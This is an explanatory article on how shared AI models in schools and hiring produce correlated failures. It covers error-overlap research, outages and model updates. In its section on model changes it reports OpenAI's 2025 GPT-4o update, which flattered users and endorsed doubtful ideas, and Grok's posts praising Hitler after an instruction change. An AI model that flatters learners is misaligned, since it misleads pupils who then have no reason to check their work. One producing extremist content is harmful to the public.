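# Correlated failures when many schools and firms use the same AI model

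## What is a correlated failure, and how many learners depend on one model?

Correlated failures are failures that occur together more often than they would if each organisation failed independently. Examples include housing crashes, when thousands of borrowers default in the same quarter, and electrical blackouts. They have become a concern in education and hiring because schools, universities and firms increasingly rely on a small number of AI models. If an AI tutor explains long division incorrectly, every class that uses it can learn the same mistake in the same week, whereas a teacher with the same misunderstanding misleads one class.

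A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its developer or others adapt to many products, such as tutoring apps. The provider is the company that builds and serves the model, such as OpenAI for the models behind ChatGPT, Google for Gemini or xAI for Grok. A deployer is a school, university, firm or public body that uses a model on its own students, applicants or customers. An algorithmic monoculture exists when many deployers rely on the same model or on models that share components. A polyculture exists when deployers rely on different models.

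In most real cases, deployers of AI tutors share some layers of the system but not others. When a pupil types a question into a tutoring app, the app adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the pupil does not see (to ask a guiding question before giving an answer, for example). The app sends both to a base model, the foundation model that composes the reply. The base model runs on a cloud, meaning computers in data centres that the provider owns or rents. A bug in the app affects only that app's users. A careless edit to its system prompt also affects only those users, though it can alter every conversation within minutes. A gap in the base model's knowledge can affect every app that uses the model, whatever its brand, and a cloud outage may stop several base models at once.

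Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the American non-profit Khan Academy, relies on OpenAI's technology, according to LA School Report. So does the app that Estonia gives its upper secondary students, which Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes as a reworked ChatGPT that asks questions before it helps. A middle-school pupil in Tennessee and a student in Estonia therefore use different products, in different languages, built on the same provider's technology. Whether they would see the same mistakes depends on which model versions the products use and how much each product corrects the model's output.

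The word monoculture comes from farming, and the US maize crop of 1970 closely fits the layered case. That year southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed roughly 15% of the crop. Farmers had planted many hybrids from many seed companies, so their seed looked varied, but most of the hybrids had inherited the same type of cytoplasm. It made hybrid seed cheaper to produce, but it also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus.

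The comparison between crop blight and a faulty AI model has limits. Blight spreads from field to field, which gives farmers downwind some warning, while a faulty model update reaches users without that delay. But a provider can withdraw a bad update in hours, whereas the farmers had to wait for the next season's seed. Blighted maize is also easy to spot, unlike a fluent but wrong explanation of fractions. Replies from one model are less uniform than a field of clones because they vary with the wording of the question, the material a teacher has uploaded and the randomness that chatbots use in choosing words. A teacher may also catch the error before it does any harm. The analogy is therefore a good reason to look for shared components, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how much risk they add.

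### A thousand schools

If 1,000 schools each have a 2% chance per year of a serious tutor failure, such as a week without service before exams or a term of wrong feedback, the expected number of failures is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20 a year. This is true whether or not the failures are linked, because expected values add. Links between failures change how much the yearly total varies around 20.

To see how, score each school 1 if it fails in a given year and 0 if it does not. With failure probability p, one school's score has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total over n schools is the sum of those n variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of schools, of which there are n(n − 1). Let every pair have the same correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 when schools fail independently and 1 when they always fail or survive together. Each covariance is then ρp(1 − p), and the total comes to:

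variance = n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

In the example n p(1 − p) is 19.6, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

| Pairwise correlation ρ | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance of a year with no failures | Chance of more than 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 4 | about 1 in 600 million | practically nil |
| 0.1 | 20 | about 44 | about 42% | about 5.5% |
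| 1 | 20 | 140 | 98% | 2% |

A correlation of 0.1 means that once one school has failed, the chance that any other given school fails in the same year is 11.8% instead of 2%. The two right-hand figures in that row depend on a further assumption, because a standard deviation does not determine the shape of a distribution. They come from the beta-binomial model, in which a background risk common to all schools varies from year to year and the schools fail independently given that risk. Other mechanisms with the same correlation give quite different distributions. For example, ρ is also 0.1 if either all the schools fail or none do in one year out of ten, and they fail independently in the other nine. Under that mechanism, there is a 1 in 500 chance each year that all 1,000 fail.

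Because the formula multiplies ρ by n − 1, even a very small correlation matters when there are many schools. With 1,000 schools, a correlation of 0.001 is enough to double the variance. Independent failures average out, so a ministry with more schools can predict the share that will fail more accurately. Correlation limits this averaging. At ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of that share never falls below 4.4 percentage points, however many schools join.

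None of this changes the risk to a single school, which is 2% in every row. If harm simply adds up school by school, a ministry has no reason to mind whether failures are correlated either, since an average of twenty failures a year does the same total harm whether they happen together or separately. Correlated failures are worse when help is scarce, because a region can find supply teachers for twenty schools but not for a thousand. They are also worse when one person depends on several deployers at once, as a job applicant does. Much of the disagreement over monoculture is about how often conditions like these hold.

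### How many learners share a model

In the largest single announcement, xAI (2025) said in December 2025 that it would deploy its chatbot, Grok, in more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador over two years and reach over a million students. Newsday, reporting on the deal, noted that xAI had earlier that year been taking down Grok posts that appeared to include praise for Adolf Hitler. A similar lapse in a national tutor could expose as many as a million students to the same failure.

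By autumn 2026 the programme was large but well short of that. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports President Bukele as saying that a pilot had run in 171 public schools for a little over a year, that the programme had since spread to more than 1,000 schools, and that it would cover every public school within 18 months. *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (Estrategia & Negocios, October 2026) also gives 1,000 schools, with a target of about 500,000 students, half of xAI's figure. The World Bank (2026), whose board approved support in March, describes a programme for public schools serving grades 2 to 11.

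It is hard to establish how much of this tutoring relies on Grok. The pilot was over a year old in September 2026, so it must have begun before xAI announced its agreement. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026) lists Grok, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs as partners for the AI tools but does not specify what each one provides. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, wrote on 30 August that Grok was "providing schooling in El Salvador". Bukele replied that news would follow but gave no details, according to Martínez's *Bukele anticipa “noticias fantásticas” sobre Grok en escuelas* (2026). The safest reading is that about a thousand schools share a tutoring programme in which Grok has some part.

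Estonia's AI Leap programme has better records. The original plan was to give about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 access from 1 September 2025 and to add 38,000 more in 2026 (Eurydice, *Estonia*, 2025). All 154 upper secondary schools joined the pilot, but the law did not yet allow schools to use AI applications in formal instruction. Students got the app only in late January 2026, after parliament had amended the law. By March, Apolitical reports, 7,700 students had activated accounts and just under half of them used the app each week, so weekly users were fewer than one in five of the students the programme was meant for. Teachers, who received both ChatGPT and Gemini, adopted them faster, and 71% had activated their accounts. In November 2026 Eurydice reported that the programme was expanding across general and vocational education in the 2026/27 school year.

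On 10 August 2026, Google (2026) opened Gemini in Classroom, an AI tab in its classroom software, to pupils of all ages and turned it on by default. Previously the default had applied only to students aged 18 and over. The change was smaller than some headlines suggested, because it covered only schools whose administrators had already allowed students to use Gemini tools, and Google's 2025 launch guide had already listed the separate Gemini app as open to all ages. Several administrators learned of the change only afterwards, according to Torney in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools*, and Jiang (2026), in *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, found schools still debating whether to permit the chatbot after it had arrived. Google did not say how many pupils were affected, but individual agreements suggest the scale.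 In *Utah State brings Gemini for Education to all K-12 schools*, Google promises access for over 708,000 students and educators from the 2026-27 school year. Singer (2026), in *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns*, reported that Miami-Dade County in Florida had rolled out Gemini to more than 100,000 high school students.

ChatGPT for Teachers reaches pupils indirectly, since OpenAI offers it only to staff. In August 2026 the company was working with more than 100 school organisations in 30 US states to give over 300,000 educators and staff access, according to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026). In its analysis of messages from January to mid-July, OpenAI counted about 900,000 on report cards and progress reports and 800,000 on lesson planning. A recurring pattern in the model's output could therefore reach a child through a lesson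 or a school report, even if the child never uses a chatbot.

Nearly all of these figures count people with access, so they overstate dependence. LA School Report describes a study of a different AI tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, although the schools expected two 30-minute sessions. A tutor that few students use cannot do much harm when it fails. Use could rise quickly, though, because the accounts already exist and a provider can make the tool more prominent on everyone's screen at once.

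### Why deployers choose the same product

Price is the most obvious reason. Google includes the Gemini app free in every edition of Workspace for Education, the office software it supplies to schools. Utah pays nothing for its agreement, and OpenAI has promised verified US school educators free use until June 2028. A small supplier that has to charge for its tutor is at a disadvantage, and a district spreading its risk over two products would have to pay for the second or at least train its staff on both.

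Vetting also pushes districts toward the same product. A district must check any product against rules on student data, which takes lawyers and months. OpenAI has signed a privacy agreement covering 16 states, so districts there can adopt ChatGPT for Teachers without each negotiating its own agreement. This helps districts that have no lawyer, but it also makes a product that has already been vetted easier to choose than one that hasn't.

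Integration can also encourage schools to use the same model. When a pupil opens the Gemini tab in Classroom and picks an assignment, Google's software passes the assignment's title, instructions and course materials to the model. A rival chatbot may explain the topic just as well, but someone has to copy the assignment into it. Where a tool is on by default, a school can become part of a monoculture without choosing to.

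Each of these reasons makes sense for a single district, but the choice may cause a problem that the district has no reason to consider. The district's own chance of a failure stays at 2% whatever its neighbours buy, while each additional school on the same product increases the spread of outcomes that a state or ministry faces. Economists call such an effect on others an externality, and nobody in an ordinary school purchase has the job of estimating it.

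### Shared benefits

The same mechanism spreads any benefit from a shared tutor, so the case for or against sharing one depends partly on how large that benefit is. Two randomised trials reported in 2026 found effects of very different sizes.

*Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team at Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in 48 mathematics classrooms, across 12 schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone (Ghahramani, 2026). The researchers asked teachers to build Gemini's Guided Learning mode into half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks, or about 12 hours. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (p = 0.029), enough to lift a median student to about the 60th percentile. Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates that gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This figure is large partly because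 students there usually gain little, an implied 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. Google, which provides the model, helped run the trial, and eight weeks is too short to show whether the gain lasts. But the team had registered the design in advance, and the estimate counts every student the schools offered the tool, including those who used it little.

The gains were much smaller in Tennessee. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools over two school years, with randomly chosen students using Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Khan Academy practice without AI produces about the same gain, so the AI tutor may have added nothing. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that one reason is that students seldom used the tutor and rarely discussed mathematics with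 it when they did.

The two trials differ in product, country, length and hours of use, so we cannot use them to rank the tutors. They suggest that much of a tutor's effect depends on how it is used in the classroom. Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, while the Tennessee students could ignore the tutor and mostly did. When local practice matters that much, schools using the same model will get different results, which makes both their gains and their losses less correlated. The schools still share whatever the provider controls. If schools choose their own tutors, some will pick one that helps and others will pick one that adds little. A ministry that picks one tutor for the whole country gives every school the same underlying product, and it cannot yet be sure which kind it has picked because the evidence is so mixed.

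## Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often give the same wrong answers, and they do so much more often than chance would produce. Researchers disagree about how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions. If a ministry bought AI tutors from two or three companies, an outage or bad update at one would not affect schools using the others' products, but the ministry would have less protection against wrong answers.

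### Agreement when both models are wrong

Counting how often two models give the same answers on an exam is a misleading test of whether they make the same mistakes, because good models match mostly by being right. Suppose two models each answer 90% of 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10, and they will pick the same wrong option by chance on roughly three of those 10. Their answers match on 81% of the exam even though they have no weakness in common. Two models with unrelated errors and 50% accuracy would match on only 33%.

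A better measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions they both get wrong. If both pick wrong options at random on a question with k options, they would agree with probability 1/(k − 1), or one time in three when there are four options.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. Helm, from Stanford University, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The other leaderboard, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on average 60% of the time on Helm, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, against 12.7% by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm did so more often than expected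 by chance.

The researchers' third dataset, which they also used to simulate a job market, contains 20 models' ratings of how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Such ratings have no answer key, so the researchers scored 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job combinations themselves and measured how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because any quirk in a human score shifts both models' apparent errors in the same direction.

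These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they differ from the correlation ρ in the example of the thousand schools, which describes how often failures coincide. Kim and colleagues also looked at all the questions that at least one model in a pair got wrong. On both leaderboards, pairs of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 24% of these questions. For two unrelated models that each scored 70% on four-option questions, the figure would be about 6%. The overlap is therefore large, but the two models give different answers to about three-quarters of these questions, so a teacher who compared them would have some warning of an error.

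### More accurate models err more alike

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement on errors. The table shows the agreement their coefficients imply. "Strong" means an accuracy one standard deviation above the leaderboard's average.

| Pair of models | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 33% | 13% |
| Different companies, average accuracy | 60% | 40% |
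| Same company, average accuracy | 62% | 46% |
| Different companies, both strong | 74% | 45% |

On Helm, two strong models from rival companies agree on their errors more often than two average models from the same company. On Hugging Face, both kinds of pairs agree about equally often. Sharing a base architecture adds almost 8 percentage points to agreement on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also agree more. On Helm, sharing a company adds two points, but this estimate is less certain than its standard error implies because the 2,485 pairs come from only 71 models and are not independent.

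This is a problem for a ministry that wants variety, because it will naturally buy the most accurate models it can find. But accurate models also make fewer mistakes, so they can share fewer wrong answers even if they agree more often when both are wrong. If two weak models are both wrong on 20% of questions and agree on 60% of those, they share a wrong answer on 12% of the exam. If two stronger models are both wrong on 8% and agree on 74% of those, they share a wrong answer on about 6%.

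Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means that two models agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 is the maximum. Chance agreement is the level that independent models with the same two accuracies would reach if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Unlike the measure that Kim and colleagues used, CAPA includes questions that the models got right and accounts for confidence. If one model gives an option a 51% probability and another gives it 99%, CAPA counts them as only partly in agreement, although both would choose it.

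Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one. This is only partly independent confirmation of Kim and colleagues' finding, because the larger benchmark comes from the Hugging Face leaderboard they analysed.

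### How much comes from the questions?

Both chance levels assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen and that every question is equally hard. On real exams, some wrong options match common mistakes. If one option on a physics question is the result of forgetting to square a number, two models with nothing in common may both choose it.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the data from the 2025 study, which Nikhil Garg also worked on. The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method could account for wrong options that nearly all models tend to pick. Once they allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

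Their second experiment suggests the opposite. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess almost vanished, even though these models probably have a lot in common. It reappeared as they added models from other companies. The method estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model in the sample has the same gap in its knowledge, the questions in that gap appear hard. Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation is right for Helm. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement.

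Goel and colleagues had used a simpler test of difficulty, grouping questions by how many models got them right. Similarity was nearly the same in every group and rose slightly for the hardest questions, so they concluded that difficulty was not driving the trend. Their check is weaker than the later one because equally hard questions can still differ in how tempting their wrong options are.

The cause of the overlap matters little to a pupil with two AI tutors, since both give the same wrong answer either way. It matters more for judging whether AI has made the problem worse. If the questions themselves cause the overlap, human teachers may make the same mistakes, in which case schools had correlated errors before they had chatbots. Neither leaderboard includes teachers' answers.

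### Measurements on newer models

The leaderboards mostly cover models from 2024 and earlier. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, asking each question five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' responses to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. Pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than expected, by about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The expected level accounts for tempting answers but not for some questions being harder than others, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the 0.14.

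Tieman and Markou also found that pairs of models overlapped less in their mistakes when their writing was less similar in structure. They collected replies to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to estimate how much structure the models' texts shared, beyond using the same characters. The excess overlap in mistakes was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. When pairs were compared by similarity in meaning instead, the figures were almost the same (0.141 against 0.139). A district therefore can't judge whether two tutors will fail separately by checking whether their replies say different things. Nobody has yet shown that choosing models by the compression measure makes a combined system more reliable.

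The multiple-choice format can also create patterns in models' errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that each of 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as would happen if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which persisted when Ali rotated the options. This pattern depended on one very small model, and the excess that remained was marginal.

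Models still share errors when questions have no answer options. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates of unknown quantities. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for repeated answers from the same model, so switching models removed only about a third of the correlation. Errors were not detectably more alike among models from the same family.

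Two studies of larger models report even higher figures, which need more caution. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors by this definition, without sharing any mistaken belief.

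The same problem may affect *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), in which models guessed the strength of statistical relationships. The errors of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash had a correlation of 0.957 over 34 quantities, slightly below the 0.986 between two Gemini models. Here, though, the researchers identified part of the cause. The models were asked how one variable relates to an outcome when the others are held fixed, but their errors leaned toward the simple relationship that ignores the others. Removing this component lowered the correlations on real datasets with overlapping variables, but not on a randomised test. Statistics students also confuse these two relationships, so two AI tutors from different companies could both reinforce the mistake.

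### Possible causes

Shared training data is the oldest explanation for why models make the same mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that more people will get the bad outcome from every deployer's system if those systems share components such as training data or a foundation model. They measured this by dividing the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently.

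To test the effect of shared data, they trained simple models for different prediction tasks on loan and census records. They trained some sets of models on the same people's records and others on separate samples of the same population. Sharing records usually raised the ratio but hardly changed overall accuracy, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

Experiments gave mixed results on the hypothesis that models built on the same foundation model fail more often on the same inputs. In an image task, contrary to the hypothesis, models that the researchers trained from scratch failed on the same faces more often than models built on CLIP, a foundation model for images. The researchers suggested that CLIP's much broader training data had kept the models built on it from learning the quirks of one small dataset. With both images and text, failures overlapped more when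 the researchers left the foundation model unchanged and trained only a final layer than when they retrained all of it. But a method that left 99.92% of a text model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as full retraining, so the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to how much failures will overlap. The experiments did not cover products that change no parameters, such as a tutoring app that only adds a system prompt.

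Rival companies train on much of the same public internet, as Spiro points out, so the finding about data could extend to them. But this extrapolates from small models and tables of records. Testing it directly would require training large models on separate bodies of text, which is very expensive. Companies also seldom disclose enough about their data for outsiders to measure the overlap.

Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, may make models' mistakes more similar. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models. For example, the similarity between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which come from different developers, was 0.04 on CAPA for the base models and 0.17 after instruction tuning. Similar tuning data could explain this, but the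 researchers compared finished models and did not vary the data.

They also compared transformers, the usual design for language models, with a Falcon model that uses a different design called Mamba. They doubted that a new architecture would be enough to make models err differently. However, the tuned Mamba model scored only 0.07 with Llama, well below the 0.17 for the Falcon transformer. They tested only one Mamba family, so the question remains open.

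A developer may also train a model on text generated by a rival's model, which could pass on the rival's mistakes. None of these studies isolates that effect. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer to limit it, but this does not rule out copying between companies. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which might lead outsiders to suspect a hidden link. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

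Models may also agree on some "errors" because the answer key is wrong. This would affect accurate models most, because faulty questions make up a larger share of the few they miss, so it could explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy. In the numerical estimates, an audit flagged 5.5% of the items as possible key errors, but removing them changed the models' average error on each item by only about 5%. This suggests that the effect is small there, but the same may not be true of the leaderboards.

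### From exam questions to tutoring

A multiple-choice exam gives every model the same few wrong answers to choose from, while an AI tutor writes its own explanation. Two tutors can both mislead a pupil about fractions in different words, and exam scores would count this as agreement only if their final answers matched. They can also reach the right answer by different faulty methods, which exam scores would not show. A tutor can ask a question or admit uncertainty, which the exam doesn't allow.

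Many leaderboard questions are also at university level, while current models get most school arithmetic right. A 60% agreement rate among errors on law or astronomy therefore doesn't show how often two AI tutors will both make a mistake when teaching a twelve-year-old long division.

A model's mistakes also vary with the instructions each school or firm gives it. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that the prompt and the institution, as well as the model, affected how closely AI marks matched human ones. A leaderboard gives every model a standard prompt, so it doesn't measure this variation. To find out whether two tutoring products share mistakes, researchers would have to give both the same pupils' questions, keep each product's own instructions, and have teachers mark the explanations as well as the answers.

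## What happens to schools when a shared AI service stops or changes?

Besides giving wrong answers, a shared AI service can go down, or its provider can change the model's behaviour, the price, the usage limits or the rules on who may use it. Any of these can affect every school on the service at about the same time. A school notices an outage at once and usually hears about a new price, but it may never notice a change in the model's behaviour.

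### The outage of 3 September 2026

On a Thursday morning in early September 2026, ChatGPT, Grok and Anthropic's chatbot Claude all stopped working for many users. The times below come from the companies' status pages and statements, which WIRED and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* collected. The last column gives the peak number of reports on Downdetector, a website where users report outages.

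| Service | Problems began (US Eastern) | Restored | Company's explanation | Peak reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | about 9:25 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | an infrastructure issue | about 1,400 |
| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | 1:05 p.m. | an outage at its Memphis computing centre | about 1,200 |
| ChatGPT | 10:43 a.m. | 12:55 p.m. | a routing error | over 35,000 |

The number of reports probably depends more on how many people use a service than on how badly it failed, since ChatGPT had the shortest outage and by far the most complaints. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes, which probably overstates how long users had no working alternative. OpenAI said it had put a fix in place by 11:17 a.m., although Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports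 a second period of errors later. Some users also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google's status page showed no incident.

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence of a shared cloud or network failure, though many press accounts blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud. Notebookcheck found no entry for the suspected region in Azure's incident history that day, and WIRED noted that Amazon's cloud and the network company Cloudflare had not reported outages either.

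A link between the Claude and Grok outages is more plausible. In May, Anthropic agreed to use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre owned by SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to answer paying subscribers' requests there. The two services failed within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to unnamed "compute partners", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). But Anthropic has not publicly tied its outage to Memphis. If Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, Grok must run on other machines, so a shared fault would have had to affect both sets of machines. ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour later, and OpenAI did not blame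 an outside cause.

The companies' uptime figures allow a rough estimate of how often their outages would overlap by chance. Over the previous 90 days, OpenAI reported 99.64% uptime for ChatGPT and Anthropic reported 99.4% for the Claude website. If their outages were independent, both would be down for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or just under three minutes a quarter. At that rate, a 93-minute overlap would happen about once every eight years. This assumes that faults are equally likely at any hour. Weekday mornings in the US may be riskier for every provider, because demand rises and engineers release changes, so overlaps could be more common even without shared equipment.

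### Effects on campuses and schools

According to Duke IT's *AI* (2026), Duke University's log of the incident, staff confirmed the OpenAI fault at 11:11 a.m., 28 minutes after it began. The fault affected ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's product for universities, and Duke's own DukeGPT. The notice gave no estimate of when service would return. Duke IT added Claude to the notice at 11:29, two hours after Claude's problems started. Staff could explain the error messages but had to wait for the providers to fix the problems.

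No cancelled exams or missed coursework have been reported, at Duke or elsewhere. In El Salvador, where Grok has some part in the national tutoring programme, the service was down from 7:30 to 11:05 a.m. local time, which is most of a school morning, but there is no published account of whether any tutoring stopped. Schools seldom record when a teacher has to improvise a lesson, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that the outage did no harm.

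How much local staff can do depends on what has failed. When one ChatGPT model became unavailable on 1 September, University of Colorado OIT's *ChatGPT Pro Model Unavailable* (2026) told users to switch to another. Four days later, Anthropic's models disappeared from the campus gateway that Duke users rely on to reach AI models, and Duke IT said its own staff were working to restore them. By contrast, Pitt Digital's *Vendor Issue Affecting Claude for Education* (2026) could only tell University of Pittsburgh users in March that the vendor was working on a fault that also affected other customers. Pitt Digital reported another vendor fault in April, which could stop people logging in, and a third in August, which kept new users from getting access but didn't affect existing users. A fault that blocks only new users is a minor problem in the middle of a term but a serious one in the week they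 arrive.

### Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. In an AI service, that component may have nothing to do with AI. On 21 July 2026, an infrastructure provider's unintended maintenance disrupted a database behind OpenAI's login system. The models kept working and people who had already signed in could continue, but some others could not log in for two periods totalling about half an hour, according to OpenAI's incident reports (OpenAI, 2026). A class trying to log in during those periods could have lost access to its AI tutor.

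Two days later, a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Service recovered after three and a half hours, but then the provider's automated protections against DDoS attacks, which flood a service with traffic, disrupted the network again. The problems lasted nearly seven hours in all, according to OpenAI.

A district cannot easily check for this weakness when it buys an AI tutor. Notebookcheck points out that outsiders can hardly tell which AI services depend on the same infrastructure. Two schools using rival tutors that share infrastructure may lose both at once, even if the models make quite different mistakes.

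Outages usually affect little teaching time, however. If they fell evenly across the week, a school with 30 hours of lessons a week would lose ChatGPT for about an hour and a half of lessons per quarter at the uptime OpenAI reported, and Claude for a little over two hours. Teachers already manage without the internet or a projector from time to time. An outage matters much more during an online exam, or if a school depends on the tutor for lessons that no teacher is ready to take over.

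### When the model changes

A tutoring app typically names a model in each request it sends to the provider. The provider may connect that name to a newer version, so the tutor's behaviour can change even though neither the school nor the app company has done anything. The app still opens and answers as usual, and a teacher who sees an odd reply has little way of knowing whether it is a one-off or every class is getting similar ones.

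OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is the best-documented case. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and the model began to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

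In a later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this had weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. Its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It did not announce the change in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, so schools had no particular reason to look for a change in the model's behaviour.

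Flattery is a more serious fault in a tutor than it might be in a general chatbot, because a pupil praised for a wrong method has no reason to check the work. Nobody seems to have measured whether the update affected schoolwork. It was in full use for only a few days, including a weekend, which would have limited any harm and made that harm hard to detect in test scores.

Grok's offensive posts of July 2025 had a different cause. xAI said that a code change late on 7 July had restored old instructions for the Grok account that answers users on the social network X, including one telling the bot not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Other instructions led it to echo the tone of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. The bot praised Hitler, and xAI turned off its replies about 16 hours after the change. Two months earlier, an unauthorised edit to the bot's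 prompt had made it bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

xAI said that the July fault was independent of the underlying model. If so, a school tutor using Grok with its own system prompt would not have received the faulty instructions. It would be a mistake, then, to assume that every scandal involving a chatbot reaches every product that uses the same model. But the underlying model did produce the posts once it had those instructions, so a careless prompt in a school product might have had a similar result.

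### What version pinning can prevent

Version pinning means an app requests a specific, usually dated, version of a model instead of whichever version the provider currently recommends. The provider leaves that version's parameters, the numbers learned in training, unchanged. An app that had pinned an earlier version of GPT-4o would have avoided the flattering update.

A new version of a model can be worse at ordinary school mathematics. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. A tutoring app that relied on such an instruction could have suddenly become much worse at this task, unless it was set to keep using the March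 version.

Pinning a model version doesn't protect a school from outages, since pinned and unpinned versions may run on the same machines. It also doesn't stop the app company from changing its system prompt, or the provider from changing the filters and software around the model. A school that stays on a pinned version may keep getting a known error in fractions after the provider has corrected it in a newer one.

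The company that makes an app usually decides when to switch it to a new model version. A school that buys a tutoring app can ask whether the company pins its model to a fixed version and how it tests a new one before switching, but the school rarely has a setting to control this itself. Schools that use a provider's own chatbot, such as Gemini in Classroom, generally get whatever version the provider supplies.

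Pinning an app to one model version can make failures less correlated for a while, because app companies that test new versions on their own schedules won't all switch on the same day. But providers eventually retire each version, and every app still using it has to switch by the same deadline. Anthropic, for example, has promised developers at least 60 days' notice, which is shorter than many school terms.

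### Changes in price, access and policy

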